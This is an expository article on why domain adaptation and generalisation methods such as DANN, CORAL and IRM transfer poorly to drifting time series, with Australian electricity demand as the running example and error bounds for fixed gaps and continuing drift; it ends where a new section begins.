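# Why domain adaptation and domain generalisation methods transfer poorly to time series whose distribution keeps changing

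## How adaptation and generalisation methods work, and what changes in a time series

Domain adaptation and domain generalisation methods aim to make a machine-learning model trained on one dataset work on another that differs from it. For example, a model trained to recognise office equipment in online shop photographs may have to recognise it in webcam pictures. Researchers developed most of these methods on images, where they know in advance which collection each picture belongs to and the difference between collections stays fixed. In a time series, a sequence of measurements over time, the process that generates the data often keeps changing after training ends, at times nobody has marked. Next year's data may not resemble anything in the training set.

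Electricity demand in eastern Australia illustrates the problem. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) distinguishes underlying demand, which is everything people consume, from operational demand, which excludes what rooftop solar panels supply. In April–June 2026, according to AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q2 2026* (2026), underlying demand averaged 24,220 megawatts, 0.2% more than a year earlier, and operational demand averaged 21,700 megawatts, 0.5% less. The averages hardly changed, but the daily shape did. Operational demand rose during the day and fell at the evening peak, because more households charged batteries by day and ran on them after sunset. The slides for AEMO's *Quarterly Energy Dynamics report* (2026) list other causes: data centres drew 117 megawatts more in New South Wales and 100 more in Victoria, industrial load grew, and warm weather reduced heating. In July–September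 2025, by contrast, AEMO (2025) found that demand grew outside daytime hours. The two comparisons cover different seasons, so weather may explain part of the reversal. Still, a model that had learned from 2025 at what time of day demand grows would have predicted growth at the wrong hours in mid-2026.

The extremes of demand moved too. At noon on 4 October 2025, operational demand fell to 9,666 megawatts, 4% below the previous record low, while rooftop solar met 61% of underlying demand (PV Tech, *Australia's NEM sets minimum demand record as rooftop solar reaches 15GW*, 2025). At the start of September 2026, demand set new record lows, down to 2 megawatts in one state (Vorrath and Hannam, *Mild winter and abundant rooftop solar sends grid demand to record lows*, 2026). Three months later, a heatwave brought the highest demand ever (Hannam, *Record renewables output and batteries protect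 grid*, 2026). For forecasters trained on data up to mid-2026, demand therefore went both below and above the training range.

### Three forms of shift

A model receives an input $x$ (temperature, hour, day of the week, recent demand) and predicts an outcome $y$. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of $(x, y)$ in the model's training data and in the data it is used on. Drift is distribution shift that continues over time. A test is in-distribution if its data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one.

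In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking them to outcomes does not. Du, Wang and colleagues (2021) write this in *AdaRNN* as $P_{train}(x) \neq P_{test}(x)$ with $P_{train}(y|x) = P_{test}(y|x)$. A December with more 40-degree afternoons is an example, provided households respond to such an afternoon as they did before. In label shift, the proportions of the outcomes change, but each outcome still produces the same kind of input. For example, someone wearing a forearm muscle sensor that recognises hand gestures might make far more fists than usual one day, but a fist still gives the same signal. In concept drift, $P(y|x)$ itself changes. A mild, sunny noon in May 2026 has the same temperature and hour as one in May 2025, but electricity demand is higher because more batteries are charging.

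The type of shift depends partly on the model's inputs. If the demand model also receives a count of home batteries, the same change becomes covariate shift, because the count has changed but the response to it has not. Du and colleagues assume that $P(y|x)$ stays fixed from period to period, and justify this for share prices by arguing that financial factors fluctuate while economic laws persist. The assumption would not hold for electricity demand if the only inputs were weather and calendar.

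### Domains and ordinary training

A domain is a set of data treated as coming from a single distribution, such as the data from one hospital, one person or one year. A domain label marks the domain an example belongs to. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes a setting in which domain adaptation starts from a source sample with outcomes and a target sample without them, and aims for a low error on the target. Domain generalisation trains on several domains and has no data from the target. Du and colleagues say the only difference between adaptation and generalisation is access to the test data. In temporal domain generalisation, the domains follow one another in time and the target is the future.

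The baseline for all of these is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ordinary training that, as *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) defines it, minimises the average loss over all training examples regardless of domain:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the weakness of pooled training with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show sand, so a network can lower its training error by classifying the landscape, and it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's. The difference suggests that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow, but pooled training does not use this difference, since grass helps in both countries. Methods that do use it start from a separate risk for each domain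 $e$, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$. Worst-case training, for instance, minimises the largest of these risks instead of their average.

### Adversarial alignment: DANN

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) are based on an idea from learning theory. If no classifier can use a model's internal features to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, a predictor that uses those features and works on the source should, under certain conditions, also work on the target.

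The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each input into a vector of numbers, a label predictor turns that vector into a class, and a domain classifier estimates from the same vector whether the input came from source or target. With $L_y$ for the label predictor's loss, $L_d$ for the domain classifier's loss, $n$ source examples and $n'$ target examples, the objective is

$$E(\theta_f, \theta_y, \theta_d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{source} L_y - \lambda\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{source} L_d + \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{target} L_d\right)$$

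Training minimises $E$ over the parameters of the feature extractor ($\theta_f$) and the label predictor ($\theta_y$), and maximises it over those of the domain classifier ($\theta_d$). The weight $\lambda$ sets how much alignment counts against accuracy on the source. A single training step runs as follows:

1. The network processes some source examples and some target examples.
2. The source examples give a label loss. Both groups give a domain loss, because the collection an example came from supplies its domain label.
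3. The gradients of both losses travel back through the network. The label predictor and the domain classifier each change so as to reduce their own loss.
4. Between the domain classifier and the feature extractor sits a gradient reversal layer. It passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the returning gradient by a negative number. The feature extractor therefore changes in the direction that makes the two domains harder to tell apart.

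*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) had introduced the gradient reversal layer a year earlier. The layer lets standard training software run the whole adversarial training process as a single, ordinary gradient descent.

Ganin and colleagues tested the idea on two interlocking half-moons of 150 points each. The target was 300 unlabelled points from the same figure, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network classified the source correctly but misclassified part of the target, while DANN separated the classes in both. The figure was rotated only once, and the rotated points were available during training. If it had kept rotating, those 300 points would no longer have matched its current angle.

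### Correlation alignment: CORAL

Correlation alignment (CORAL) needs no second classifier. It compares the domains through the covariances of their features, that is, how widely each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, built the comparison into neural-network training. For $d$ features, with source covariance matrix $C_S$ and target covariance matrix $C_T$, the loss is

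$$\ell_{CORAL} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\|C_S - C_T\|_F^2$$

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. Take two uncorrelated features, with variances 4 and 1 in the source and 1 and 1 in the target. The matrices differ in one entry, by 3, so the loss is $9/16$.

Training minimises the CORAL loss together with the classification loss on the source. Sun and Saenko explain that a network trained on the CORAL loss alone could bring it to zero by sending every input to the same point, which would make classification impossible. They weighted the two losses to be about equal by the end of training. On a benchmark of 31 kinds of office object in three image collections, the method averaged 72.1% accuracy over six source–target pairs, against 70.1% for the same network without adaptation. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma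 spectroscopy* (2026) includes the same loss, again with a trade-off weight, among its adaptation methods.

CORAL matches only covariances, and *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) lists the neglect of higher-order structure as a limitation. CORAL also ignores shifts in the mean of the features it aligns, which matters for series with a trend. Covariance measures spread around the mean, so the CORAL loss is zero if the only change from source to target is that each feature rises by a constant. A rise in the raw input can still change the covariances deeper in a network.

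### Invariant risk minimisation: IRM

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that both kinds of alignment may make the wrong thing equal across domains. For example, temperature has a different distribution in January and in July, but it is also a main cause of electricity demand. A method that forces the features of the two months to look alike may therefore discard temperature. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) lets the features differ but requires their relation to the outcome to agree. It searches for a representation of the data on which the same predictor is optimal in every training domain.

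Their worked example has three variables. $X_1$ is random with variance $\sigma^2$, the outcome $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. So $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect. The two training domains differ only in $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains, while a regression on $X_2$ gives 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. A regression on both variables puts nearly all the weight on $X_2$, because with noise this large $X_2$ predicts $Y$ better than $X_1$ does. ERM on the pooled data therefore relies on $X_2$. In a new domain with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the best weight on $X_2$ in a regression on both variables would be about 0.09, and if something disturbs $X_2$ itself, the error can grow without limit.

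Taken literally, IRM requires solving a separate optimisation problem for each domain inside a larger one. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\right\|^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor and $w$ is a dummy multiplier on its output, fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether scaling the output up or down would lower the loss in domain $e$. If it would, the predictor is not optimal there, and the penalty grows.

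For a predictor $cX_2$ and squared error, the gradient is $2c(21c - 20)$ in the domain with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $2c(41c - 40)$ in the domain with $\sigma^2 = 20$. No nonzero $c$ makes both gradients zero. For $cX_1$, the gradient is $2c\sigma^2(c-1)$, which is zero at $c = 1$ for every $\sigma^2$, so a heavy enough penalty drives the solution to $X_1$.

With only one domain, the penalty has no effect, because $c = 0.952$ satisfies it perfectly. The number of domains the method needs depends on the number of unstable features, which are features whose link with the outcome varies between domains. For linear representations, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that IRM recovers the invariant predictor when there are more training domains than unstable features. When there are as many domains as unstable features, or fewer, a predictor that uses only unstable features can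 have a lower training risk than the invariant one.

The methods thus differ in what they must have before training can start:

| Method | Outcomes | Domain labels | Domains in training | Data from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | For all training data | None | Any number, pooled | None |
| DANN | For the source | Source or target | One source and the target | A sample without outcomes |
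| CORAL | For the source | Source or target | One source and the target | A sample without outcomes |
| IRM | For every training domain | For every example | At least two that differ, often many more | None |

Researchers also use DANN and CORAL for domain generalisation, by aligning several training domains with one another. This requires a domain label for every training example instead of a sample from the target domain.

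### Where domains come from in a time series

*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a set of benchmarks for time series, distinguishes two ways of dividing such data into domains. Source domains divide the data by where it comes from, such as different people, devices or hospitals. For a smart watch that monitors health, each person can be a domain, and the goal is a predictor that works on a new wearer even though wrists differ in size and hair. Time domains divide the series itself into periods. Heart rate is usually low at night and higher by day, so a model that relies on the hour may raise a false alarm when the wearer works a night shift.

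Source domains are close to the original image problem. Each recording comes from one person, whose identity serves as the domain label, and the difference between two people can stay roughly constant. Time domains fit less easily because one series may pass through several of them. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues had to rewrite each method's loss to average over the labelled time steps in a domain rather than over whole examples. Five of the eight methods they compared with ERM, including IRM, could not be applied to forecasting without significant changes.

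One of their datasets is Australian electricity demand, which they divide into 13 time domains by month and holiday. Every domain occurs in both training and testing, so the task is to do well in all seasons. This is a useful test of seasonality, but it leaves out the kind of change that AEMO recorded between 2025 and 2026, because May 2025 and May 2026 would have the same label.

### What continuing drift takes away

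Apart from calendar periods, the regimes in a time series have no labelled boundaries. Households added batteries one at a time, so no single date separates demand before batteries from demand after them. Du and colleagues formalise this by assuming that a series consists of $K$ periods, each with its own distribution, and that both $K$ and the boundaries are unknown. They cut the training series into ten equal parts and search for the grouping that makes the periods most dissimilar. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Representation Learning for Time Series Classification*, study muscle-sensor signals, whose distribution changes between people and within one person over time. They treat the data as a mixture of latent domains, which are groups with their own distributions but no labels, and infer the labels during training before applying DANN's gradient reversal. They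 still have to guess the number of groups, so they tried values from 2 to 10 and tuned for the best out-of-distribution performance. In real use, one has to do this model selection, the choice of settings and checkpoints, without data from the future.

Time periods also have an order, unlike domains such as photographs and sketches. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the common practice of shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets destroys information about how the distribution varies. In a time series, shuffling also lets a model train on Thursday's data and be tested on Wednesday's. The direction of past change may carry some information about the next step, but DANN, CORAL and IRM don't use the order, so renumbering the years would not change their results.

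The usual theory also assumes that examples are drawn independently, but practitioners generally cut a time series into overlapping windows. A year of hourly demand gives 8,593 one-week windows if each starts an hour after the last, and neighbouring windows share 167 of their 168 values. The same year contains only 52 weeks that do not overlap, and even those depend on one another through the weather and the season. A large target sample may therefore hold little information about the target distribution, and a random split puts near-copies of the training windows into the validation set. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series*, Wu, Teng and colleagues (2025) note that error bounds for series need a substitute for independence, usually an assumption that dependence fades as the time between observations grows.

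Outcomes arrive late or not at all. The true values for a 30-day forecast are complete only after 30 days, so the most recent forecast that anyone can score in full is a month old. Outcomes that have become available after such a delay are called matured outcomes. A gesture recogniser may never get any, because nobody records which gesture the wearer intended.

The deepest difference concerns the target. A fixed gap involves one source distribution and one target distribution. If $R_t(f)$ is the risk of a model $f$ under the distribution at time $t$, a model trained up to time $T$ and used for $\tau$ further steps faces

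$$\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+\tau} R_t(f)$$

in which every term may come from a different distribution. A sample of unlabelled data from June describes June. One can align the model to it, and by September the sample describes the past. Collecting new samples and repeating the alignment is possible, and test-time adaptation goes further by updating the model from the very data it is predicting on, but either way the adjustment follows the change.

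Researchers have studied the consequences with several kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question. Error bounds show what follows from stated assumptions, and sometimes that no guarantee is possible without them. In experiments with constructed drift, the researcher knows exactly what changed and when, but real series may change in other ways. Benchmarks on sensor recordings use real signals but mostly test on new people or devices, so they are less informative about later times. Benchmarks on dated data pose the real problem by training on early years and testing on later ones, but each contains a single history, so a method may do well by luck. Hospital records and logs of prediction systems in use show how working models performed, though many causes acted at once. Trials on live streams and forecasting experiments can measure whether updating a model is worthwhile, provided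 that the tester releases outcomes no earlier than they would have arrived in practice. Audits of pretrained forecasters, which are large models applied to new series without further training, can examine behaviour around a known break, as long as the model's training data end before it.

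## Theory: error bounds for one fixed gap and for continuing drift

An error bound is an upper limit on how often a model can be wrong on new data, under stated assumptions about where those data come from. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved the bound behind DANN and many related methods in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers one source and one target. Other bounds cover distributions that keep changing, and they depend on different quantities, above all the speed of the drift.

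### The bound for one source and one target

Take a yes-or-no prediction. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the share of source cases that a model $h$ gets wrong, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ the share of target cases. Then every model $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ (all linear classifiers, for instance) satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d(S,T) + \lambda$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is what ordinary training reduces.

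The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how much source and target inputs differ, counting only differences that matter to the model class $\mathcal{H}$. Any two models in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of models, so it lies between 0 and 2. We can estimate it without outcomes by training a classifier to separate source inputs from target inputs. The fewer mistakes the classifier makes, the larger the estimated divergence. DANN's domain classifier performs this test on the network's features throughout training.

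The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)$ that any single model in the class can reach. Call that model $h^*$, and write $\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)$ for the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the source. The proof takes three steps:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$$
$$\varepsilon_T(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$$
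$$\varepsilon_S(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$$

On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the divergence between source and target, the rate at which they disagree is higher on the target than on the source by at most half that divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

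Concept drift affects $\lambda$. Suppose a model predicts from weather and calendar whether electricity demand will exceed a fixed level. On mild, sunny noons, which make up a fifth of all cases, the answer was no last year and is yes this year, because home batteries now charge at that hour. The weather is the same in both years, so the divergence is zero. Any model gives the same answer for these noons in both years and is wrong in one of them, so its two error rates sum to at least 0.2. A model that was perfect last year is wrong in 20% of cases this year. A sample of this year's inputs would not reveal the problem, because $\lambda$ includes the target error, which can't be computed without target outcomes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expected labelling to differ little between domains in practice. Their main examples came from language, where a verb is still a verb in a newspaper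 or an email. There is less reason to expect this of a series that people keep changing by buying new equipment.

The full bound also has a sampling term, because one estimates the divergence from finite samples. With $m$ unlabelled examples from each domain, and a confidence level of $1-\delta$, it is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $d$ is now the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its complexity: the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. For $d = 10$, $m = 10{,}000$ and 95% confidence, this term alone is 0.57, worse than guessing. It falls to 0.07 with a million examples, provided they are independent, which overlapping windows from one series are not. The bound explains which quantities matter, but it rarely gives a number that someone could use to decide whether to deploy a model. It is also an upper limit. A large $\lambda$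 removes the guarantee, and a given model may still do well.

### What unlabelled target data cannot settle

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no algorithm can escape the joint-error term, however much labelled source data and unlabelled target data it receives. A small divergence and a small joint error together guarantee success, even for plain ERM, but assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition.

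Their construction numbers a row of closely spaced points from left to right. The source contains only the odd points, all with outcome 0, and the target contains only the even points. The even points all have outcome 1 in one possible world and outcome 0 in another. The learner receives identical data in both worlds, so it produces the same model, whose target errors in the two worlds sum to 1. In at least one world, it therefore does no better than random guessing. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no input occurs in source and target with different outcomes. The divergence is tiny because a threshold cannot separate interleaved points. To show that covariate shift and a small joint error are also insufficient together, they placed the target in a narrow region that made up only a small fraction of the source.

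This matters for time series because their inputs hardly ever recur exactly. Two afternoons almost never have the same temperature, hour and demand over the preceding week, for example. When no input recurs, past and present data are consistent with covariate shift whatever the outcomes were, unless one assumes that similar inputs have similar outcomes.

Reweighting, a common way to use an unlabelled target sample, gives more weight to past examples that resemble current inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give a pair of cases that show it can help or harm. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with outcome 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and outcome 1 elsewhere. The model can only choose a threshold, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it. ERM puts the threshold at 0.7 and gets the 10% of cases above 0.9 wrong. Now suppose all target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. If their outcome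 is still 1, ERM gets every target case wrong, while reweighting moves the threshold to 1 and gets every case right. If concept drift has changed their outcome to 0, the results are reversed. The source data and the target inputs are the same in both cases, so they can't show which method to use.

### How aligning the inputs can do harm

Alignment methods such as DANN and CORAL try to lower the divergence by changing the features. They can raise $\lambda$ in the process. The plainest case is label shift. Suppose outcome 1 makes up 50% of cases in an earlier period and 80% in a later one. If a network's features have the same distribution in both periods, any prediction computed from them also has the same distribution, so the model predicts outcome 1 in some share $p$ of cases in both. A model that predicts an outcome more or less often than it occurs must be wrong at least as often as the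 difference:

$$\varepsilon_S \ge |p - 0.5|$$
$$\varepsilon_T \ge |0.8 - p|$$
$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge |p - 0.5| + |0.8 - p| \ge 0.3$$

If the aligned model is perfect in the earlier period, it is wrong in at least 30% of cases in the later one. A model without alignment could in principle be right in both. If alignment is only partial, so that the shares of predicted 1s differ by $g$ between the periods, the same argument gives a minimum error of $0.3 - g$ in the later period.

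Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version in terms of the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let $Y$ stand for the outcomes and $Z$ for the features. If the outcome distributions of source and target are at least as far apart as the feature distributions, then

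$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\right)^2$$

For a change from 50% to 80% and perfect alignment, the distance between the outcome distributions is 0.27 and the right-hand side is 0.037. This bound is much weaker than the 0.3 from direct counting, and Zhao and colleagues note that it is not necessarily the tightest. But it holds for any method that predicts from learned features, even one that uses separate feature extractors for source and target.

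Their tests on images of handwritten digits and house numbers fit the argument. They trained DANN on four pairs of digit datasets in which the ten digits occur in different proportions. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the decline, but finding the peak requires target labels.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that align features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. That is too strong for small differences. If the share of outcome 1 moves from 50% to 52%, direct counting gives an unavoidable error of 0.02, and alignment may reduce error by more than that elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues suggest aligning the label distributions as well, but leave open when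 this is possible without target outcomes. For a future period, one would also have to forecast the label proportions.

Alignment can also fail when the proportions stay the same. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the upper half has outcome 1. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the lower half has outcome 1. The rule "predict 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is right in both domains, so $\lambda = 0$. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes both fill the range from 0 to 1 and match perfectly, but every point in that range then has outcome 1 in one domain and 0 in the other. Any model that uses the shifted inputs therefore has error rates in the two domains that sum to 1. Subtracting each domain's own mean, a routine step for a series with a trend, would have the same effect here because it removes the difference in level that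 distinguishes the domains.

### Several past domains and a future outside them

Domain generalisation has no target sample to align with, so its bounds compare the target with combinations of the training domains. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) contains a clear example. For $K$ training domains $\mathcal{D}_i$ and any weights $\pi_i$ that sum to 1,

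$$R_{\mathcal{T}} \le \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i R_{\mathcal{D}_i} + L\, W_1\Big(\mathcal{T}, \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i \mathcal{D}_i\Big)$$

where $R$ is the risk, $L$ limits how fast the loss can change, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other.

A seasonal series can keep this distance small. If the training data include several summers and winters, some mixture of them may resemble next July. With a steady trend, the distance grows. Suppose midday demand was 12, 11 and 10 gigawatts in three training years and keeps falling by 1 gigawatt a year. The closest mixture puts all the weight on the latest year, and it is 1 gigawatt away from next year, 2 from the year after and 5 from the fifth. The guarantee weakens as the distance grows, and reducing the risk on the three training years, however evenly,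 does not reduce that distance.

### Drift and the length of the training window

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also analysed the case where some target outcomes are available and the model is trained on a weighted average of target error, with weight $\alpha$, and source error, with weight $1-\alpha$. This average differs from the target error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\frac{1}{2}d(S,T)+\lambda)$. Setting $\alpha=0.8$ reduces this bound to a fifth of its value under source-only training, but the model then depends mostly on the small target sample, which increases random error.

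Learning under drift poses the same trade at every moment, with recent data in the role of the target sample. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, set out the standard analysis, which goes back to the early 1990s. One labelled example arrives per step, independent of the others. The distribution, meaning inputs and outcomes together, changes by at most $D$ from one step to the next. The learner trains on the $w$ most recent examples, with a model class of VC dimension $d$. Ignoring constants, its error above that of the best model for the present moment is at most of order

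$$E(w) = \sqrt{\frac{d}{w}} + wD$$

The square root is the random error from having only $w$ examples. The term $wD$ covers the fact that the oldest example comes from a distribution up to $w$ steps away. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{d}\,w^{-3/2} + D = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w^* = \left(\frac{d}{4D^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

Putting this back into $E(w)$ gives an error of about $1.89\,(dD)^{1/3}$. This is the cube-root law.

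For $d = 10$ and $D = 0.0001$, the best window is about 630 examples and the error about 0.19. Other windows do worse:

| Window $w$ | Random error $\sqrt{d/w}$ | Drift error $wD$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 630 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 10.00 | 10.01 |

If the drift is ten times faster, the best window shrinks to about 136 examples and the error rises to 0.41. Pooling 100,000 past examples pushes the bound above 1, so it no longer limits the error rate.

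With a fixed distribution, the error goes to zero as data accumulate. Under drift, the bound has a floor proportional to the cube root of the drift speed, so halving the floor requires drift eight times slower. A longer archive does not lower it. The best window for tracking the drift can also be too short to cover other seasons. If each step is an hour, 630 steps are 26 days, and a model trained on that window would have no data from other seasons.

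The formula also leaves out delay, because it gives the error for the distribution at the time of the latest labelled example. If outcomes arrive $h$ steps late, or the forecast is for $h$ steps ahead, every training example is $h$ steps further from the target, which adds $hD$. A delay of 30 days in hourly data adds 0.07 to the 0.19 above.

How much the error floor matters depends on the kind of drift. Mazzetto and Upfal prove a matching lower bound. For any algorithm, some sequence of distributions within the drift limits produces an error of the same order with probability at least 1/8. So no method can beat the cube-root law on every series that drifts at rate $D$. But the worst sequence keeps moving away from where it was, and real series need not. In one of their examples, the distribution changes by exactly $D$ at every step but never gets further than $D$ from its present state, because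 the outcomes of two small groups of inputs flip back and forth. All past data are then nearly as good as new, so training on the whole archive is best, and the same $D$ that made the bound for 100,000 pooled examples uninformative would cause almost no harm.

### Choosing the window when the drift rate is unknown

The formula for $w^*$ contains $D$, which practitioners do not know. Mazzetto and Upfal give a procedure that does not need it:

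1. Start with the most recent example, so that the window length $r$ is 1.
2. Compare the latest $r$ examples with the latest $2r$.
3. If the difference is no larger than chance could produce, double the window and repeat.
4. If it is larger, stop and train on the latest $r$.

The comparison is a search for a model in the class whose error differs between the newer and older halves of the longer window. For yes-or-no outcomes, this takes one round of ordinary training on both halves together, with the outcomes of the newer half flipped. A model that does well on this combined data fits the older examples but predicts the newer outcomes wrongly, so the relation must have changed.

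The error is then at most a constant times the lowest value of the bound over all window lengths, even though the learner does not know the drift in advance. If there was no drift, the window very probably grows until it covers more than half of the data, so the random error is at most about 1.4 times what the whole archive would give. However, the constant in the general guarantee is large, because the proof multiplies the random error by 21. For a window of 630 examples, 21 times 0.13 is far above 1, so the guarantee is uninformative. The procedure also needs outcomes, independent observations and a model class for which the comparison is feasible, and exact comparison takes too much computation for many classes. A follow-up, *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024), estimates the random error from the data instead of assuming the worst case, which can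 tighten the bound, but it covers only estimating how often each of a set of discrete values occurs.

The window always runs back from the present without gaps, so it cannot skip a period in the middle. In early December in the Southern Hemisphere, the most useful data for forecasting a heatwave may be from last summer, with a winter in between. If winter differs enough from summer to trigger the stopping rule, the procedure discards last summer's data too.

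### Weighting the past

Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, let the learner give each past step $t$ its own weight $q_t$. Their bounds do not require the series to be stationary, and they drop the usual assumption that dependence fades with time. The central quantity is the discrepancy

$$\text{disc}(q) = \sup_{f}\left(\mathbb{E}[f(Z_{T+1})\,|\,Z_1,\dots,Z_T] - \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t\,\mathbb{E}[f(Z_t)\,|\,Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}]\right)$$

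Here $Z_t$ is the input and outcome at step $t$, and $f$ is the loss of a model in the class. The discrepancy is the largest amount, over all models in the class, by which the expected loss at the next step exceeds the weighted expected loss in the past. With high probability, every model's expected loss at the next step is at most its weighted past loss, plus the discrepancy, plus a term that grows with the complexity of the class and with $\|q\|_2$, the square root of the sum of squared weights. For equal weights on $w$ examples, $\|q\|_2$ is $1/\sqrt{w}$, so, as in the window formula, concentrating the weight on relevant examples lowers the discrepancy but raises the random error.

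The weights need not favour recent data. Kuznetsov and Mohri give the example of a random walk around a circle, in which the chance of stepping forward depends on the current position. Equal weights generally leave a positive discrepancy. Using only past moments when the walk was at its current position makes the discrepancy zero, however long ago those moments were. Similarly, a model of electricity use could learn about a 40-degree afternoon from earlier 40-degree afternoons. This works if the rule for the next step has not changed. If households now respond to heat differently because they own batteries, reweighting past hot afternoons may not remove the discrepancy.

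In general, then, the bound does not shrink to zero as the series grows. Kuznetsov and Mohri show that one can estimate the discrepancy from data under additional assumptions, which they consider mild. Some such assumption is unavoidable because the discrepancy depends on the distribution at step $T+1$, and no data from that step exist yet.

Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, obtain more by assuming more. They suppose that each period's distribution is a random distortion of one common parent distribution, the sum of many small, unpredictable changes. In each small region of the data, a random factor $W^t$ makes cases more or less frequent in period $t$. If training gives weight $\beta_k$ to the data from $k$ periods ago, the expected error above the best possible is, for large samples, proportional to

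$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(W^{T+1} - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k W^{T+1-k}\big)^2\Big] + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k^2\, r_{T+1-k}$$

The expectation measures how poorly the weighted past data match the next period. The sum is the random error, where $r$ is large for periods with few examples. Unlike the other results, this is an equality, so it gives the best weights rather than the weights that minimise a worst case.

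Several common practices are special cases. If samples are so small that random error dominates, pooling all past periods is best. If samples are large and each period's distortion partly carries over from the previous period, with correlation 0.7, then with 30 past periods the latest gets a weight of 0.71 and each of the others 0.01. A slightly more complex pattern of carry-over gives weights that decline exponentially with age.

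This differs sharply from the advice for steady drift, under which old data become worse with every step. In the model of Jeong and colleagues, the distribution always fluctuates around the same parent distribution, so old data never become useless. Jeong and colleagues intend their weighting for what remains after removing trends, seasons and known breaks, and they list the combination of systematic and random change as an open problem.

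Their experiments suggest that the weights help modestly. They used the new weights to retrain the last layer of existing networks on American school-yearbook portraits from before 1970, then tested the networks on later portraits. Average accuracy rose from 80.9% to 84.0% for ERM, from 75.8% to 81.3% for CORAL and from 78.0% to 80.2% for IRM, but did not improve for a form of worst-case training. Each average covers three training runs, whose standard deviation was often above 3 points. In forecasts of the volatility of 15 stock indices from 2006 to 2012, the weights beat both pooling and using only the latest ten weeks, but did no better than ordinary exponential weighting.

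### Learning how the distribution changes

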